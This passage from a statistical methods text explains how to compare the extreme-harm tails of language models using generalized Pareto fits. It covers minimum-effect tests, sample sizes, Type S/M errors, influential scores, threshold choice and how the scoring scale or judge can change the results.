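| 0.14 | 0.04 to 0.24 | Significant | Undecided |
| 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.09 | Significant | Smaller than matters |
| 0.01 | −0.03 to 0.05 | Not significant | Smaller than matters |

The top row is the toy pair with 50 exceedances per model. The test against zero gives the same result for the top and bottom rows, although the data in the bottom row are far more informative. It also gives the same result for the three middle rows, although their verdicts all differ.

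The verdicts are reliable only if the minimum effect is well chosen. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a limit of 5 percentage points to test whether eight models were equivalent, because those models differed from another group by 30 to 48 points. The study also set limits of 3 and 7 points. Checking several limits is good practice, but a difference within the limit could still matter to users, even if it is small compared with other gaps between models.

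Some studies avoid choosing a tolerance by reporting the smallest one that their data would support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), with more than 11,000 paired trials, does this so that its conclusion does not depend on a chosen limit. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports similar figures but warns that they only exclude larger effects and do not establish equivalence. This seems right, because a reader still has to decide whether the excluded effects matter. For the toy pair, the smallest supported tolerance is 0.62, which excludes very little of interest.

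Testing against zero is useful for checking that an apparent difference is not just noise. But two different language models are unlikely to have exactly equal shapes, so with enough data the test will nearly always reject equality. The alternative is to test against the smallest effect that matters. Riesthuis and Cribbie, in *A literature review on minimum-effect testing*, credit Murphy and Myors with bringing this approach to psychology in 1999. Lakens explains in the textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* that a significant result from such a test is also practically significant by construction.

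Testing against a minimum effect requires a larger sample than testing against zero. If the true difference in ξ is 0.25 and the minimum effect is 0.10, the test has a margin of 0.15 instead of 0.25, and needs about 2.8 times as many exceedances for the same power. Showing equivalence can be even harder. With 50 exceedances from each of two exponential tails, the 90% interval extends 0.33 either side of the estimated difference, so even two identical estimates would not be enough to conclude that the shapes are within 0.10 of each other.

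## How many extreme scores are needed to detect a difference?

With 50 exceedances per model, an evaluator comparing models A and B had only about a 20% chance of detecting a difference that has large consequences further into the tail. A short calculation before collecting any outputs gives the number of exceedances needed to raise this chance to an acceptable level.

### The sample-size bound

Suppose both models have k exceedances and roughly the same shape ξ, and the evaluator fits each GPD by maximum likelihood. Each estimate has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k. If the samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is

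SE = (1 + ξ) × √(2/k).

A two-sided test at the 5% level needs an estimated difference of at least z₁ × SE, where z₁ = 1.96. The estimates scatter around the true difference Δ, so if Δ were exactly z₁ × SE, only half of them would reach significance. To get 80% of them over the line, Δ has to be another z₂ = 0.84 standard errors higher. So Δ has to be at least (z₁ + z₂) × SE, and solving for k gives

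k ≥ 2(z₁ + z₂)²(1 + ξ)²/Δ².

Zhou uses this bound to plan comparisons of language models. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, 2(z₁ + z₂)² is about 15.7. The table gives the number of exceedances needed from each model, and the last column converts the ξ = 0 figures into the number of prompts needed when the threshold is the 95th percentile.

| True difference Δ | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.25 | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 0.9 | Prompts, ξ = 0 |
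|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 9,810 | 14,130 | 22,670 | 125,600 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 2,450 | 3,530 | 5,670 | 31,400 |
| 0.20 | 393 | 613 | 883 | 1,417 | 7,860 |
| 0.50 | 63 | 98 | 141 | 227 | 1,260 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of exceedances needed. A higher threshold also increases the number of prompts needed, since 1,570 exceedances above the 99th percentile would take 157,000 prompts per model.

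The size of difference a study can detect also depends on the shape itself. Zhou planned for ξ near 0 and capped the study at 30,000 prompts per model, but the first fits gave shapes of about 0.9, which turned out to be an artefact of the scoring scale. If the shapes had really been that high, the study would have had 80% power only for differences of about 0.19 or more.

When the two shapes differ a lot, the evaluator should replace 2(1 + ξ)² with (1 + ξ_A)² + (1 + ξ_B)². If models A and B have shapes of 0 and 0.25, this gives 322 exceedances each, or 6,440 prompts.

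Other features of the design change the requirement for a difference of 0.10 near ξ = 0:

- If the models share prompts and their shape estimates have a correlation of 0.25, the requirement falls by a quarter, to about 1,180.
- If the evaluator compares eight models in all 28 pairs with a Bonferroni correction, it doubles to about 3,150.
- If one model has fewer than 785 exceedances, no number from the other model is enough. This can easily happen with a common threshold, because the safer model passes it less often.

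All these figures are minimums. They rely on the large-sample standard error, and they assume that the GPD fits above the threshold.

### What a small sample can detect

Most evaluators have a fixed set of prompts, so it is more useful to solve the formula for the difference that a given k can detect. The table lists these differences for shapes near 0.

| k per model | Prompts | Smallest significant estimate | Difference detected with 80% power |
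|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 1,500 | 30,000 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

A difference of 0.56 is very large. If both models have σ = 1 and the same exceedance rate, and one has an exponential tail, the heavier-tailed model would produce about 750 times as many failures above u + 10. With 50 exceedances, the detectable difference rises to about 0.82 once we account for the larger standard error of estimates for a heavier tail.

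Differences in failure rates often take fewer prompts to detect. Detecting a halving of a 1% harm rate takes about 4,670 prompts per model by the standard formula for comparing two proportions, with the same power and significance level. This advantage disappears for rarer harms, since a halving from 0.1% would take about 47,000 prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, finds the same scaling for tests that produce no harmful output. Such a result on 458 prompts shifts the odds tenfold towards a harm rate of 0.5% rather than 1%, and the number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the rate.

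Fitting a tail does not always help with rare harms either. *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions* (Ahn, Juneja and colleagues, 2025) compared simple counting with a common extreme value method on heavy-tailed data. Even when the data followed a GPD exactly, the extreme value method needed more samples for the same accuracy unless the target probability was below about one in a million. The extreme value method they tested uses a version of the Hill estimator, which is biased for most GPDs, so maximum likelihood would probably do better. Still, an evaluator who only wants the rate of failures that already appear in the sample has little reason to estimate ξ first.

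### Zhou's simulation

The bound applies to an ordinary z-test. Zhou's rule is stricter because it requires that the two 95% intervals not overlap and that the estimated difference exceed 0.10. The first requirement alone raises the constant in the formula from 15.7 to about 26.

To simulate this rule, Zhou drew 80 pairs of samples for each combination of true difference and k, and built each interval from 80 bootstrap resamples.

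With a true difference of 0.20, 61% of pairs passed at k = 500 and 94% at k = 1,000. With a difference of 0.15, 79% passed at k = 1,000 and 90% at k = 1,500. The z-test formula would give 80% power with 393 exceedances for a difference of 0.20 and 698 for a difference of 0.15.

With a true difference of exactly 0.10, which is the floor, the pass rate levelled off at about 46%. More data cannot raise it above 50%, because about half of all estimates will fall below the floor. Even a true difference of 0.12 would need about 4,000 exceedances per model to reach an 80% pass rate.

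Zhou considers this intended, since the rule should reject a difference that could plausibly be below the floor. The practical advice is to plan for a difference of about 1.5 times the floor. An evaluator who collects 1,570 exceedances per model, the number the formula gives for 0.10, should expect good power only at about 0.15.

The pass rates for the larger differences are probably somewhat too high. With 80 resamples, the ends of a percentile interval fall near the third-lowest and third-highest resampled estimates, which tends to make the interval too short. By the large-sample formula, if the 95% intervals were exact, about 64% of pairs with a difference of 0.15 and 1,000 exceedances would pass, rather than 79%, and reaching 80% would take around 1,340 exceedances. Each simulated rate also has noise of about five percentage points, because Zhou ran only 80 trials per combination.

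### What a significant result means when power is low

An evaluator with a small sample may still find a significant difference, and it is tempting to think that a difference large enough to show up in so little data must be real and large. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, explain why this is wrong. They imagine repeating a study many times with the same design and looking only at the significant results. They then calculate two quantities:

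- The Type S (sign) error rate is the share of these results that point in the wrong direction.
- The exaggeration ratio, or expected Type M (magnitude) error, is the average size of these estimates, ignoring their sign, divided by the true effect.

If the estimate is roughly normal and the true difference Δ is positive, the calculation is short. With Φ as the normal cumulative distribution function,

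power = Φ(Δ/SE − 1.96) + Φ(−Δ/SE − 1.96).

The second term is the chance of a significant result in the wrong direction, so dividing it by the power gives the Type S error rate. Gelman and Carlin estimate the exaggeration ratio by simulation, and *A note on Type S/M errors in hypothesis testing* (Lu, Qiu and Deng) derives an exact formula for it.

Suppose the true difference in the shape parameter ξ is 0.05, both values are near 0, and each model has 100 exceedances. The standard error is then 0.141 and the power is 6.4%, so about 64 of 1,000 such evaluations would give a significant result. In about 10 of those 64, the wrong model would appear heavier-tailed. Every significant estimate would be at least 0.28 in absolute value, more than five times the true difference.

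The table gives the same calculation for other cases. "Least" and "average" are the smallest and average sizes of significant estimates, as multiples of the true difference.

| True difference | k | Power | Least | Average | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 6.4% | 5.5 | 6.7 | 16% |
| 0.05 | 500 | 12% | 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.4% |
| 0.05 | 1,500 | 28% | 1.4 | 1.9 | 0.2% |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 80% | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.0001% |
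| 0.10 | 100 | 11% | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.5% |
| 0.10 | 500 | 35% | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.06% |

According to Gelman and Carlin, wrong signs become a serious problem when power is below roughly 10%, and exaggeration when it is below roughly 50%. For models A and B with 50 exceedances each, significant estimates would almost always have the right sign, but they would average about 0.57 when the true difference is 0.25.

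The true difference assumed in a power calculation has to come from outside the data. If the evaluator with 100 exceedances per model observes a difference of 0.30 and uses it to calculate power, the result is 56%, when the real power is 6.4%. Gelman and Carlin instead used outside evidence to assess a study that reported a 17-point difference in voting preferences between women at different points in their menstrual cycles, with a standard error of 8.1 points. Polls from the period suggested that a real difference would be 2 points at most. Assuming a true difference of 2 points, the study had 6% power, a 24% Type S error rate and an average exaggeration of 9.7 times.

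Evaluators of language models have much less outside evidence to draw on. Some comes from Zhou, whose pilot estimated a difference of 0.28 from 100 exceedances per condition, while the full run estimated only 0.009. Without better evidence, it makes sense to try several small values, such as 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10, and report the results for each.

Some statisticians doubt that these calculations are worth reporting. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* recommends testing against a minimum effect instead of calculating Type S (sign) errors, and reporting the critical effect size (the smallest estimate that could be significant) or a bias-adjusted estimate instead of the exaggeration ratio (Type M error). Lakens (2025), who co-wrote that paper, goes further in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”* and calls Type S errors conceptually incoherent. Gelman replied in the same post that he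 and Carlin still recommend using Type S and Type M errors regularly, although he rarely needs them in his own work because he rarely selects results by significance.

Part of this dispute is about which probability matters. The chance that a 5% two-sided test gives a significant result in the wrong direction is never above 2.5%, however low the power, and is 1% in the example with 100 exceedances. The 16% is the share of significant results that are in the wrong direction, which is the relevant figure for a reader if evaluators mostly publish significant results.

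A sceptic can also make almost any result look bad by assuming a tiny true difference. The critical effect size requires no such assumption and takes one line to report. With 100 exceedances per model it is 0.28, so no estimate near a true difference of 0.05 could have been significant. The exaggeration ratio is still useful for showing how misleading a significant estimate could be.

### Removing the largest scores

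Even a comparison with reasonable calculated power may depend on one or two outputs. A simple check is to remove the largest score, refit the GPD and see how much ξ changes.

McNeil (1997), in *Estimating the Tails of Loss Severity Distributions Using Extreme Value Theory*, tested how much a single loss changes tail estimates. The data were 2,156 Danish fire insurance losses from 1980 to 1990, of which 109 were above a threshold of 10 million kroner. The estimated shape parameter was 0.50, with a standard error of 0.14. It fell to 0.39 without the largest loss, of 263 million kroner, and rose to 0.60 when McNeil instead added an invented loss of 350 million. The estimated level that one loss in 1,000 exceeds was 95 million kroner in the original fit, 77 million without the largest loss and 118 million with the invented one.

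Each change in ξ was about as large as Zhou's minimum for a publishable difference. Suppose two models have 100 exceedances each and estimates of ξ of 0 and 0.40, which gives p = 0.02 for the difference. If removing the second model's worst output lowered its estimate by 0.11, as in McNeil's data, p would rise to about 0.08.

For maximum likelihood, the effect of a single score has a simple approximation. If the tail is exponential with σ = 1, removing an excess y changes the estimated shape by about

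−(y²/2 − 2y + 1)/k.

With k = 100, removing an excess of 2 raises the estimate by 0.01, removing an excess of 5 lowers it by about 0.035, and removing an excess of 8 lowers it by about 0.17. The effect grows with the square of the excess, so a single wrong score far into the tail can distort the estimate much more than several near the threshold.

For a comparison of two models, the evaluator can proceed as follows:

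1. Keep both thresholds fixed and remove the largest score from the model that appears heavier-tailed. Refit its GPD and recalculate the difference and the p-value.
2. Restore that score and do the same for the other model.
3. Repeat with the top two, three and five scores, first from each model separately and then from both.
4. Read the outputs whose removal changes the conclusion.

If the evaluation includes several outputs per prompt, the evaluator should remove all of a prompt's outputs together. The evaluator should also try removing several scores at once, because when two extreme scores are similar, removing only one can leave the estimate almost unchanged even if the pair has a large effect on it.

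Removing the top scores from any sample makes its tail look lighter, even if every score is correct, so a large drop in the estimate of ξ does not show that the removed score was a mistake. In the idealized exponential sample of 100 excesses used earlier, removing the largest lowers the estimate by 0.05, removing the top three by 0.12, and removing the top five by 0.17. An evaluator who removed five "outliers" from only one model could create or conceal a difference larger than Zhou's floor. To judge whether a drop is unusual, the evaluator can simulate samples from the fitted GPD, remove the same number of top scores from each, and compare the drops.

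McNeil advises checking the largest values for accuracy but not discarding them as outliers when the aim is to learn about the tail. In an evaluation, this means reading the outputs that received those scores and checking whether the judge scored them properly. The evaluator should correct any wrong scores and apply the same check to the top scores of both models. If an output really is as bad as its score indicates, the score should stay in the analysis.

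If an evaluator knows that an output was extreme but cannot trust its exact score, it is better to treat the score as censored, meaning known only to be at least some stated value, than to delete it. Specialized estimators exist for related problems with heavy tails. *Data-adaptive trimming of the Hill estimator and detection of outliers* (2018) estimates both the shape of the tail and the number of top scores that are outliers. Its tests include samples of 500 Pareto observations with ten planted outliers. *Extreme Value Analysis Without the Largest Values* (2017) estimates the shape when the top of the sample is missing, for example when the largest 200 of 10,000 observations have been removed. Both methods were developed to use much more of the far tail than 50 exceedances provide.

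*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar check to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Removing two votes, or 0.003% of the data, changed the top-ranked model. The method uses an approximation to find influential votes, then removes them and recalculates the ranking exactly. Any reversal it finds is real, but it can miss others.

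An evaluator can check an estimate of tail shape by removing one output at a time and refitting. If removing an output reverses the conclusion, the conclusion depends on that output. The estimate may still be far from the truth even if no removal changes the conclusion, because every refit uses nearly the same sample.

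## How much does the verdict depend on where the tail begins?

The sample-size calculations above assume that the GPD fits the scores above the threshold. Raising the threshold makes this assumption more plausible but leaves fewer scores to fit, which increases the sampling error. Moving the threshold can change both models' estimated shape parameters, and sometimes which model appears heavier-tailed.

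### Bias against sampling error

A low threshold includes ordinary scores, which may thin out at a different rate from the extreme ones. Second-order theory describes how quickly this problem shrinks as the threshold rises. For a common class of distributions, the gap between the effective shape at a threshold and the limiting shape is proportional to pʳ, where p is the share of outputs above the threshold and r is a positive number that measures the speed of convergence. Halving the gap means discarding half of the outputs above the threshold if r = 1, and three quarters of them if r = 0.5.

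Suppose the limiting shape is 0, r is 1, and the estimate has a bias equal to p. For 1,000 prompts, the errors are as follows, with the last column combining bias and sampling error (the square root of the sum of their squares):

| Threshold | k | Standard error | Bias | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98th percentile | 20 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| 95th | 50 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 90th | 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
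| 80th | 200 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The total error is smallest at about 79 exceedances, near the 92nd percentile. With 10,000 prompts, it is smallest at about 370 exceedances, near the 96th percentile. Belzile and Davison advise against using the same percentile at every sample size, because a larger sample allows a higher one.

In practice an evaluator cannot calculate the best threshold this way, because the bias and r depend on the far tail. Belzile and Davison consider second-order quantities so hard to estimate that using them in data analysis seems impossible.

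### When speed of convergence looks like shape

Models whose tails converge at different speeds have different biases in their shape estimates, so the biases don't cancel when the evaluator subtracts one estimate from the other. Adding more prompts at that percentile doesn't remove the remaining bias.

Belzile and Davison fitted GPDs to samples with at least a million exceedances, so sampling error is negligible. The table shows the fitted shape parameters for some standard distributions.

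| Distribution | 90th percentile | 95th | 99th | Limiting shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.09 | 0 |
| Weibull (shape 0.75) | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Lognormal | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Student t, 6 degrees of freedom (absolute values) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The shape fitted to a normal distribution is still negative at the 99th percentile. It is closer to zero than the effective shape given earlier because the fit also uses scores further into the tail.

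If one model had normal scores and another had lognormal scores, their fitted shapes at the 95th percentile would differ by 0.37, although both shapes tend to 0 further into the tail. About 140 exceedances per model would give an 80% chance of finding this difference significant. The lognormal distribution also looks heavier-tailed than the Student t at all three percentiles, although the Student t has the heavier tail in the limit.

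Whether this is an error depends on the claim. Within the range of the data, lognormal scores do thin out more slowly than normal ones. Belzile and Davison's lognormal fit above the 95th percentile gives an estimate within 0.1% of the true value for the score that one output in 1,000 exceeds, whereas a fit that assumes the limiting shape of 0 gives 68% of the true value. The same ranking may not hold for far rarer outputs, so a claim about heavier tails should state the range of severity or rarity it covers.

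### Stability plots and automatic rules

Analysts usually look for bias with a parameter-stability plot. They fit a GPD at each of several thresholds and plot the estimated shape, with confidence intervals, against the threshold. If the GPD holds above some level, the true shape is the same at every higher threshold, so they pick the lowest threshold above which the estimates look flat. A related plot shows the average excess over each threshold, which should follow a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ).

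A flat plot can also result from slow convergence. The lognormal shape falls only from 0.28 to 0.22 between the 80th and 99th percentiles. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error at the 99th percentile is about 0.39, so the plot could not reveal the drift. Even a sharp change can be hard to see. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes*, by Murphy, Tawn and Varty, shows stability plots for three simulated data sets with an abrupt change at a known threshold. The estimates from the smallest data set, with 480 observations, varied so much that it was hard to judge where they became stable.

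A Hill plot does the same for the Hill estimator, with k on the horizontal axis. The curve is often very jagged, and Hoga (2019), in *Where does the tail begin?*, mentions the "horror" plots in the literature. Belzile and Davison explain that the curve behaves much like a random walk, which often has flat stretches that mean nothing.

Stability plots don't show whether the GPD fits at any of the thresholds, so another group of methods tests the fit directly. *Automated Threshold Selection for Extreme Value Analysis via Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (2016) describes the general approach, which is to select the lowest threshold above which the GPD fits adequately. There are two difficulties:

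- With few exceedances, a test has little power to reject a bad fit, so passing it is weak evidence.
- The tests at different thresholds reuse the same scores. Rules that control the error rate over a sequence of tests usually require independent p-values, and Belzile and Davison point out that these are not independent.

Rounding scores can also affect which threshold a method chooses. In Belzile and Davison's simulations, rounding the data caused an average change of about 57 percentage points in how often one such method chose the lowest threshold. This happened because the software compared rounded data with unrounded simulations, so an evaluator whose judge gives whole-number ratings would have to round the simulated scores too.

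Other automatic rules choose the threshold that gives the best predictions. Murphy and colleagues compare observed and fitted quantiles over many bootstrap samples and take the threshold with the smallest average discrepancy. Hoga chooses the k whose estimated quantiles score best under a rule from forecasting. He also warns that standard theory treats k as fixed in advance. Researchers have proved that, under one popular rule for choosing k from the data, the Hill estimate is not approximately normal in large samples, even if the data are exactly Pareto.

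### How far the methods disagree

Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 procedures for choosing a threshold. In one simulation, they applied 18 methods that use GPD fits to samples of 2,000 from 16 distributions, with thresholds between the 80th and 98th percentiles. The goal was to estimate the level that one observation in 1,000 exceeds. They compared the estimates with the true level and found that the best threshold was usually between the 87th and 90th percentiles. Many of the automatic methods chose the 80th, the lowest available.

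No method for choosing the threshold was best for every distribution. Depending on the method, a typical error was 1.6 to 2.0 times the error at the best threshold for exponential data, and 2.2 to 3.2 times for lognormal data. Two of the more reliable approaches were a method that gives extra weight to the fit in the far tail and a Bayesian average over thresholds. Belzile and Davison also question searching for a "correct threshold", since most distributions change gradually from ordinary to extreme values and don't have one.

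On the Padua rainfall series, with 3,311 summer totals from 1878 to 2016, the methods gave these results:

| | Methods using GPD fits | Other methods, mostly using the Hill estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Exceedances kept | 34 to 663 | 1 to 665 |
| Estimated shape | 0.07 to 0.24 | 0.20 to 0.51 |
| 100-year rainfall | 108 to 125 mm | 48 to 348 mm |

The estimate of 48 mm is plainly wrong, because more than 40 days in the 139 summers were wetter. Even on this single data set, the shape estimates from the GPD methods alone span 0.17, more than the difference of 0.10 that Zhou requires between two language models.

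Disagreement can be worse in smaller samples. Murphy and colleagues analysed 154 flood peaks from the River Nidd in Yorkshire. Three automatic methods for choosing the threshold gave shape estimates of 0.26, 0.20 and −0.15, the last with a 95% interval from −1.00 to 0.70. For two of the methods, the chosen threshold changed greatly with the list of candidate thresholds, which few reports would mention.

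### Why neighbouring thresholds agree

Similar shape estimates at the 95th, 94th and 93rd percentiles are weak evidence of stability, because the estimates share most of their data. With 1,000 prompts, the 50 values above the 95th percentile are also among the 60 above the 94th and the 70 above the 93rd.

For exact Pareto tails, the Hill estimate is an average of k independent terms, and lowering the threshold by one score adds one term and leaves the others unchanged. Two estimates that use k₁ and k₂ exceedances, with k₁ smaller, therefore have a correlation of √(k₁/k₂). In large samples the same holds for maximum likelihood if the GPD fits above the lower threshold, and the standard error of the difference between the two estimates is

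(1 + ξ) × √(1/k₁ − 1/k₂).

For an exponential tail, the estimates from 50 and 60 exceedances have a correlation of 0.91, and their difference has a standard error of 0.06. The estimates themselves have standard errors of 0.14 and 0.13, so both can be wrong by 0.2 in the same direction and still agree closely.

The highest and lowest GPD shape estimates for Padua were 0.24, with 100 exceedances, and 0.07, with 645. If the true shape is about 0.1 above both thresholds, the same formula gives their difference a standard error of about 0.10. The gap of 0.17 is then 1.7 standard errors, which is not unusual for the largest gap among many methods. The data are compatible with a single shape above the lower threshold, but they don't show that there is one.

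### A common score or a common quantile?

A comparison of two models can set the threshold at the same score for both, or at the same quantile of each model's own scores. With real scores, this choice often affects the true shapes, though it would not if both tails followed a GPD above the lower of the two thresholds.

Suppose two models both have Weibull scores like those in the table of fitted shapes, but one model's scores are four times as large. A shared threshold at the safer model's 99th percentile is then at about the other model's 80th percentile. In very large samples, the fitted shapes would be about 0.05 for the safer model and 0.11 for the other, although the two distributions differ only in scale. Thresholds at each model's own 95th percentile would give 0.07 for both.

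A common quantile also gives both models the same k, so most of the small-sample bias cancels. But the two tails may contain very different behaviour. The worst 5% of a cautious model's outputs might be mildly rude, while another model's worst 5% give dangerous instructions. A common quantile is usually the better choice for a test of shape, and the evaluator can report failure rates above a common score separately.

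Using an automatic rule to set each model's threshold separately is riskier, because one threshold may end up at the 80th percentile and the other at the 97th. Belzile and Davison suggest similar thresholds for dependent series, a suggestion that would apply to models that answer the same prompts.

### How trying several thresholds inflates false positives

Suppose two independent models have identical Pareto tails, and an evaluator tests for a difference at the 5% significance level, once with the tail starting at the 95th percentile and once at the 90th. With 1,000 prompts per model, the tests use 50 and 100 exceedances per model, so their statistics have a correlation of 0.71. In 1,000 such evaluations, about 50 would be significant at each threshold and about 17 at both, so 83 would have at least one significant result. An evaluator who reports whichever result is significant has a false-positive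 rate of 8.3%, not 5%.

Medical statisticians face this problem when they test a clinical trial's results repeatedly as patients enrol. Lowering the threshold adds exceedances to the earlier ones, just as enrolment adds patients, and the test statistics have the same correlations. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated the error rates for tests at equally spaced sample sizes and the significance level that each test should use to keep the overall error rate at 5%.

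| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false positive | Corrected level for each test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.029 |
| 3 | 11% | 0.022 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.016 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.011 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.0075 |

For 1,000 prompts, the row for five tests covers thresholds at the 98th, 96th, 94th, 92nd and 90th percentiles, which leave 20 to 100 exceedances. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* cites simulations of testing five times as data accumulated, which gave almost the same rate as that row, 14.3%. With so few exceedances, the normal approximation behind Pocock's figures is rough for tail shapes.

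The tests at the five thresholds are not independent, so the overall false positive rate is lower than the 23% that five independent tests would give. For the same reason, the corrected level of 0.016 is less strict than the 0.01 that a Bonferroni correction would require. Any correction for comparing several pairs of models is applied in addition to this one.

This can happen even to an honest evaluator. Someone who looks at a stability plot of the difference between two models and picks the region where the difference seems clearest has in effect tested every threshold on the plot.

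### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to fix one threshold before seeing the scores. The test then has its ordinary error rate, apart from any bias. For 1,000 prompts, the 90th percentile may well be a better choice than the customary 95th. It doubles the number of exceedances, and the best thresholds in Belzile and Davison's simulations were at or slightly below it. However, they were estimating a high quantile of one distribution, and a lower threshold makes differences in convergence speed more likely to affect the result. The evaluator can report results at other thresholds as a sensitivity check without choosing among them.

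A simultaneous band allows the evaluator to look at every threshold in a range and choose freely. It widens the intervals so that, in 95% of repeated studies, all of them contain their true values at once. Armstrong and Kolesár (2014), in *A Simple Adjustment for Bandwidth Snooping*, developed such bands for averages over windows of different widths. When every observation in a window has equal weight, the cut-off that replaces 1.96 depends only on the ratio of the widest window to the narrowest. Because the terms of the Hill estimate accumulate in the same way, the corresponding ratio for thresholds is the largest k divided by the smallest:

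| Largest k ÷ smallest k | Cut-off |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 2.48 |
| 3 | 2.60 |
| 5 | 2.70 |
| 10 | 2.80 |

An evaluator who searches every threshold between 50 and 150 exceedances and keeps the cut-off of 1.96 would have a false-positive rate of about 20%. Correcting for the search raises the cut-off to 2.60, and 80% power at any one threshold then requires about 50% more exceedances. Searching a wider range requires only slightly more, because the cut-off rises very slowly as the range widens.

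Armstrong and Kolesár also discuss a stricter rule, under which a difference is claimed only if it is significant at every threshold. This rule needs no correction, but it is typically very conservative because the intervals at the highest thresholds are wide.

If an automatic rule chooses the threshold, the evaluator can repeat the choice inside each bootstrap resample. Murphy and colleagues do this in three steps:

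1. Redraw n scores with replacement and run the selection rule on the resample.
2. Run a parametric bootstrap above the selected threshold.
3. Repeat for many resamples and take the percentiles of all the results.

They tested this on samples of 1,000 with about 279 observations above the true threshold and ξ = 0.1. When the bootstrap treated the selected threshold as known, nominal 95% intervals for extreme quantiles contained the true value only 79% to 83% of the time. Repeating the threshold selection in each resample raised this to 94% or 95% and made the intervals about 50% to 60% wider. On samples of 2,000 from a normal distribution, it raised coverage from 51–75% to 76–87%, which is still too low because the resamples have the same bias as the original data.

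To compare two models, the evaluator would apply the same rule for choosing the threshold to both in each resample of prompts. A computer has to be able to repeat the rule, so the evaluator could not choose the threshold by eye.

Averaging over thresholds avoids having to choose one. The Bayesian method in Belzile and Davison's comparison weights each threshold by how well its fit predicts left-out extreme observations. It was competitive for every distribution they tried. For Padua, it estimated a shape of 0.13 and a 100-year rainfall of 119 mm, both within the range of the other GPD methods. The weights were often nearly equal, so a plain average over a few thresholds fixed in advance may do almost as well. That average gives a single difference and a single p-value, so it needs no correction for multiple comparisons.

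The standard error of such an average has to account for the scores that the estimates share. For 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 exceedances and shapes near 0, the average of the five estimates has a standard error of about 0.12. A single estimate from 65 exceedances would have the same standard error, even though the five sample sizes add up to 300.

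## Can the scoring scale or the judge create a difference?

An evaluator chooses the severity scale and the classifier or judge that assigns the scores. Like the choice of threshold, either choice can change a tail's estimated shape, which can make two similar tails look different.

### The same outputs on three scales

Many safety classifiers output a probability p that a text is harmful. An evaluator can also express this score as odds, p/(1 − p), or as log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. All three scales rank the texts in the same order.

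Suppose the log-odds have an exponential tail with rate λ, so the chance of a score above x is proportional to e^(−λx).

- On the log-odds scale, ξ is 0 and σ is 1/λ.
- On the odds scale, the chance of a score above w is proportional to w^(−λ). This is a Pareto tail with ξ = 1/λ.
- On the probability scale, a score lies within a small distance d of 1 when the odds exceed about 1/d, which has a chance proportional to d^λ. The tail ends at 1, and ξ = −1/λ.

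For two models with rates of 2 and 4, the shapes are:

| Scale | Rate 2 | Rate 4 | Heavier-looking tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Odds | 0.5 | 0.25 | Rate 2 |
| Probability | −0.5 | −0.25 | Rate 4 |

The model with rate 2 produces extreme scores more often. On the probability scale these scores cluster near the upper limit of 1, so the model's tail looks lighter.

A short formula shows where the differences come from. If a smooth increasing function g converts the old scale to the new one, the effective shape just above a threshold u is

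new ξ = old ξ + σ × g″(u)/g′(u).

The ratio g″/g′ is positive where the conversion stretches the upper end of the scale and negative where it compresses that end. It is 0 for a linear conversion, 1 for log-odds to odds, and 1 − 2p for log-odds to probabilities. On the probability scale, the effective shape in the example is therefore (1 − 2p)/λ, which is positive for thresholds below 0.5 and negative above. This may partly explain why Zhou found a heavy tail at one threshold and a bounded tail at a higher one with the same toxicity probabilities.

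Because the formula multiplies g″/g′ by σ, a difference in scale between two models can turn into a difference in shape. Two exponential tails above u = 3, with σ = 1 and σ = 2, both have ξ = 0. If the evaluator squares all the scores, their effective shapes near the threshold become 0.33 and 0.67.

Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan (2010), in *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling*, derived this formula for power transformations and showed the effect on estimates from North Sea wave data. The estimated shape was −0.12 for wave height and 0.11 for its square, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. The estimated 100-year wave was 14.7 metres when they analysed height and 16.3 metres when they analysed the square and converted back to height. Engineers have reason to analyse the square because the drag force on an offshore structure is proportional to it.

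A claim that one model has a heavier tail is incomplete without the scale and a reason for choosing it. The best reason would be that equal steps on the scale correspond to equal amounts of harm. Classifier scores rarely have this property, because a text with log-odds of 12 gets a more confident classification than one with log-odds of 8 but is not necessarily more harmful. Zhou recommends log-odds for probability classifiers because they have no upper limit, but does not claim they are the only or best choice. Wadsworth and colleagues instead treat the power as an unknown parameter and include its uncertainty in their forecasts. With 50 exceedances, this would widen intervals that are already very wide.

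### How judges use a scale

Language models don't treat a 0 to 10 scale and a 0 to 100 scale as equivalent, so asking a judge to use one instead of the other may change ξ, even though simply multiplying the scores by 10 would not. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) changed only the numerical range in the judge's instructions and converted all the scores to a common scale. With one shifted range, 24% of the scores differed by more than 10 points from those on a five-point reference scale.

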